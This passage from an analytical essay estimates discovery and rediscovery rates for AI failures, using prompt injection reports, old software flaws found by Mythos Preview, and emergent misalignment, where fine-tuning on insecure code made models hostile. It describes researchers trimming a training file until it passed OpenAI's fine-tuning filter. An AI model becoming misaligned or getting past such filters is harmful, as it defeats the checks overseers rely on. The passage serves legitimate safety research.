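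The opposite mistake is to treat every prompt injection as the same failure. Tenable's finding and Rehberger's both use the general idea that became public in 2022, so neither is an independent rediscovery of that idea. But each also includes a possibly new way into a specific product. Two people who separately find the same way into NotebookLM have independently discovered that weakness, even if both learned about prompt injection from Willison.

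When one failure affects many models, people may report it to different companies. If someone had told another developer in June 2022 about the attack that Preamble reported in May, neither company would have seen a duplicate report.

### The record that would permit an estimate

To estimate a discovery rate, developers or bounty programmes would need to record a few facts about every report, including those without duplicates. The prompt injection case shows how many of these facts can be missing even for a famous failure.

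| What to record | Preamble | Goodside |
|---|---|---|
| Date found | Early May 2022 | Unknown, at the latest 11 September |
| Date reported or published | Private report on 3 May; preprint on 5 September | Public posts on 11 September |
| What the finder had read or heard | Unknown | Unknown; the preprint was six days old |
| System and task | GPT-3, mainly classification | GPT-3, translation |
| How someone judged the two finds to be the same | Comparison afterwards, with no stated rule | Same |

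When reporters submit a report, they could list what they had already read, before they know whether the report is a duplicate. Asking them later is less reliable, because money or credit may by then depend on the answer. They should also note which tools they used, because people who share a tool tend to find the same things.

To judge whether two reports describe the same failure, a developer could keep a copy of the affected model and run both reporters' inputs on it several times. It could then check whether a defence that stops one set of inputs also stops the other. This test would be imperfect because a broad defence may stop unrelated attacks and a narrow one may stop only certain wordings. It would help if the judges did not know the dates or the reporters' names and had decided beforehand whether to compare general ideas or weaknesses in one product.

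Even a fairly small record can improve on single cases. Suppose a developer keeps 100 reports confidential for 90 days each and receives independent duplicates of five. The waiting time adds up to about 9,000 days, so the estimated average wait for a duplicate is about 1,800 days, or five years. The 95% interval runs from about two to 15 years. Its upper end is about seven times its lower end, compared with 146 times for a single gap. If the developer decided that two of the five duplicates were different failures, the estimated average would rise to about eight years.

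## How long a failure went unfound, and other evidence from before publication

Many failures have no known duplicate report or concurrent paper, but people can often work out how long a failure existed before its first known discovery. If capable people had years to find it and did not, the discovery rate in those years was probably low.

The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 had been in the code since 1998. If people had searched for such flaws with constant effort, we could treat the 27 years it went unfound as a single gap and apply the earlier interval formula. The average wait would then be between about 7 and 1,070 years. Even at the lower end, the chance of someone else finding the flaw within a year would be only 13%.

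However, this flaw was picked out for its age. Carlini and colleagues describe it as the oldest of the thousands that the model had found so far. Suppose that programs contained 1,000 flaws in 1998, and that each took four years to find on average. About one would still have gone unfound for 27 years by chance, and it would have been the one singled out. The limit of seven years is therefore too high for a flaw selected this way.

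But luck is a less likely explanation if some flaws are much harder to find than others, as the browser records suggest. So the age of the OpenBSD flaw is still good evidence that the past discovery rate was low, although we can't use it to work out how low.

The length of time a flaw went unfound is better evidence that it was hard to find when people were looking for flaws. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. That history of testing suggests the flaw was harder to find than one that lasted as long in a program nobody examines.

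A programmer made the underlying mistake in FFmpeg in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Counting from 2003 would overstate how long the vulnerability went unfound by seven years.

### When a new tool arrives

Effort changed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April, when Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May.

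The discovery rate may rise far more than this average for a flaw that the new model can find. By the earlier estimate, a second search of a thousand runs would have had about a 63% chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw. If other groups had run three such searches a year, they would have taken four months on average to find the flaw, which nobody is known to have found in the previous 27 years.

The counterfactual rediscovery time depends on the discovery rate in the months after publication. Dormancy helps estimate that rate only if it is counted from when the last thing a finder needed became available, which may be a tool, a model or a motive. Anthropic's team had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month when it published. Counting from the start of that testing, the interval for the average wait runs from eight days to about three years, but it applies only to people who had that model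 and used it as heavily as the team did.

It is not always clear which of the things needed to find a flaw came last. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws, and that the rise in discoveries may reflect a surge in spending, since Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, after maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI scanners. If older models were good enough, the time the flaws went unfound should be counted from when somebody became willing to pay for the search.

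An analyst can also choose the starting date to suit the answer. Something new happens shortly before almost any discovery, so anyone who looks for the missing ingredient afterwards can make nearly any dormancy seem short. One check is to try the same task with the older tools and the same budget; if that works, the new tool was not necessary.

### Discoveries that could have come earlier

In *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg called a discovery "postmature" if it came later than it could have. Scientists must have been able to make it earlier with the methods of the time, understand it in terms they already used, and appreciate its implications.

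Zuckerman and Lederberg use the example of Lederberg's own discovery, made with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria can recombine their genes, a form of sexual reproduction. They argue that the experiment was technically feasible by 1908, when Browning used drug resistance to mark strains of another organism.

Almost nobody thought to investigate whether bacteria could reproduce in any way other than dividing. In 1875 Ferdinand Cohn had classified them as "fission fungi", which reproduce only by dividing, and bacteriologists came to dismiss signs of variation as contamination. Bacteriologists were mainly interested in disease, while geneticists preferred larger organisms. Even the Dutch microbiologist Martinus Beijerinck, who had developed suitable methods and doubted other parts of Cohn's doctrine, accepted that bacteria only divide.

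In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty identified DNA as the substance that could turn harmless bacteria into virulent ones. This made it much more important to know whether bacteria have sex. Lederberg had a research plan by July 1945, joined Tatum's laboratory in March 1946 and observed recombination in early May. Tatum had come to the problem independently.

The dormancy is 38 years counted from 1908, but only two counted from 1944. Two people had arrived at the same question by 1946, which suggests that the discovery rate had risen a good deal. But a rival could easily have missed the result, because the techniques of 1946 reveal recombination in only about 5% of strains of the species they used.

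Zuckerman and Lederberg also report that the chemist Linus Pauling saw no reason why he could not have discovered the alpha helix, a common structure in proteins, 11 years earlier "after a few hours of work". The discovery was delayed because he had not begun the search, having been busy with problems that seemed more important.

The criteria establish when people could have made a discovery, which may be long before anyone would have made it. Applying them also requires hindsight, as Zuckerman and Lederberg acknowledge, and Lederberg was judging his own work. They tried to limit the problem by checking his memories against documents from the time.

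### Applying the criteria to emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only to write insecure code also becomes hostile on unrelated subjects, seems to meet all three criteria starting in August 2024, when OpenAI let outside developers train GPT-4o further. GPT-4o was one of the two models in which Betley's group found the strongest effect. The insecure-code examples came from an older Anthropic paper. Researchers could certainly have understood the result and seen why it mattered, because they had been publishing on how further training weakens a model's safety since 2023.

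In *Finding emergent misalignment*, Jan Betley says the group came across the effect during extra experiments for an earlier paper. He dates the discovery to between about November 2024 and January 2025, so the failure went unfound for roughly four months, too short a delay to call the discovery overdue.

The dormancy could have started earlier. Owain Evans, who leads the non-profit Truthful AI and worked on the study, told 80,000 Hours that weaker models showed much less of the effect when trained on the insecure code, but that other training data later produced it in them too (Qureshi, 2026). OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to further training in August 2023. If testers could have noticed the effect in that model, the dormancy lasted about 16 months.

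| Discovery | Count starts with | Dormancy | 95% interval for the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD flaw | Flawed code, 1998 | 27 years | 7 to 1,070 years |
| OpenBSD flaw | Tests of Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 1 month | 8 days to 3 years |
| Bacterial recombination | Suitable method, 1908 | 38 years | 10 to 1,500 years |
| Bacterial recombination | New importance of the question, 1944 | 2 years | 6 months to 79 years |
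| Emergent misalignment | Further training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 2023 | About 16 months | 4 months to 53 years |
| Emergent misalignment | Further training of GPT-4o, August 2024 | About 4 months | 5 weeks to 13 years |

The two OpenBSD intervals do not overlap because they are estimates of the discovery rate under different conditions. For emergent misalignment, the average wait is very uncertain whichever starting date is used.

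Betley's account gives some reason to think others might have missed the effect. OpenAI's automatic filter rejected the group's training file, and Betley removed suspicious examples until the rest passed. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter filter would probably have hidden it. He then happened to ask the model how well it was aligned with human values, which was not the purpose of the experiment. Its answer was surprisingly low, and a colleague suggested testing it. The question that exposed the problem, in its final wording, produces a misaligned reply only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have had about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

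But nearly every discovery looks lucky when someone retraces the route to it. The discovery rate also includes all the other routes, and later work suggests there were many. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, trained models on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and on data about scatological preferences. It classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned, similar to the 4.0% that other researchers had reported after training on deliberately bad code.

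These routes may also be easy to miss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) says later studies mostly presented their variants as chance finds too. But those researchers already knew such an effect existed, so their finds were not independent rediscoveries.

The discovery rate probably rose after publication in any case. In his April talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. Anyone who repeated the original experiment on that model would have been more likely to notice something wrong, so the discovery rate before publication may be a poor guide to the rate afterward.

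### Predictions made before the result

Before publishing, Evans's group also surveyed researchers who did not know the results. According to his description, quoted in *On emergent misalignment*, participants read a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

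*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* says that the experts failed to predict the result and calls the survey pre-registered, meaning the group recorded its plan in advance. Evans called it a "little survey" in the 2026 interview, so the sample was probably small.

The design guards well against hindsight bias because participants could not tell which results were real. After publication, several people on Twitter said the result was obvious, and Evans answered one of them by citing the survey. Some of them may have expected it, but only a prediction made beforehand could show that.

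A survey of this kind measures surprise, and a surprising result can still have a high discovery rate. Betley's group did not expect the result either. Suppose 300 people are training models on narrow tasks, and each has a 2% chance per year of noticing odd answers on other subjects and following them up. Together they would average six finds a year, or one every two months, even if all of them would have called the result surprising beforehand.

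A small survey may also miss the researchers most likely to find the result independently. If 20 researchers took part and none expected the result, up to about 14% of all researchers could still have expected it, with 95% confidence. In a field of 1,000 people that would be 140, and it could take only one of them running the experiment to find the result.

However, the survey gave participants a question they might never have asked. Filan (2025), interviewing Evans for a podcast, said that it would not have occurred to him to test for the effect. Similarly, a participant who rated a listed result as likely might not have thought of the experiment or spent a month on it. Asking participants which experiments they planned to run in the next year, before showing them the list, could have given evidence about the discovery rate.

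### Searching without having read the answer

A more direct test is to have people or AI agents search for a failure they have not read about. Researchers can run hundreds of AI agents under the same conditions, but the failure may have been in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues turned to unknown flaws partly for this reason.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on older text. For example, Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained only on English text published before 1930. Its builders avoided using modern AI models to convert scanned pages into text, because those models can insert present-day facts.

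*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking TypewriterLM, a model whose knowledge should end in 1913, and others like it about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cut-off suggests that later text got into its training data. The check is less likely to catch leaks about obscure events, because a modern model chose the events, which skews the results towards those it knows.

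*SciTBERT* (2026) provides a separate model of scientific and technical text for each year from 2013 to 2025. Even each model's tokenizer, which splits text into words and parts of words, is built only from text up to that year. Otherwise, the tokenizer might treat a term that became common later as a single unit, which would be a small hint that the term was going to matter.

Yearly steps are still coarse for AI failures. Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, so the 2022 model's training data may include text about it, while the 2021 model's data lacks the months of research just before the discovery. SciTBERT is also trained to fill in missing words, so it could help measure how close earlier papers came to an idea, but it could not search for a failure by itself.

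These models are groundwork for rediscovery experiments, which would also need carefully chosen questions. Researchers could ask a model with a 1913 cut-off how to find out whether bacteria recombine their genes. A workable experiment in the answer would support the claim that the method was available by then. But the prompt would have supplied the question that bacteriologists failed to ask for decades. Asking the model what was worth investigating about bacteria would be a fairer test of whether it could have made the discovery.

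To test whether a recent AI failure can be rediscovered independently, researchers could use an ordinary model whose training ended before publication, without internet access. Telling an agent to look for broad changes in a model trained on insecure code would reveal most of the emergent misalignment finding, while an agent told only to study the effects of further training would have to search much longer.

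Even an experiment without hints measures how many hours of searching it takes to find a failure under set conditions. Suppose 30 capable testers who have not heard of a failure each search for up to 40 hours. Four find it, after 15 hours on average, and the other 26 search for the full 40. Together they search for 1,100 hours, so the estimate is 275 hours of searching per find, with a 95% interval from about 110 to 1,000 hours.

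As with the software tests, the rediscovery time then depends on how much people would have searched without the publication. The average wait would be five and a half months at 50 hours of searching a month, and more than 11 years at two hours a month.
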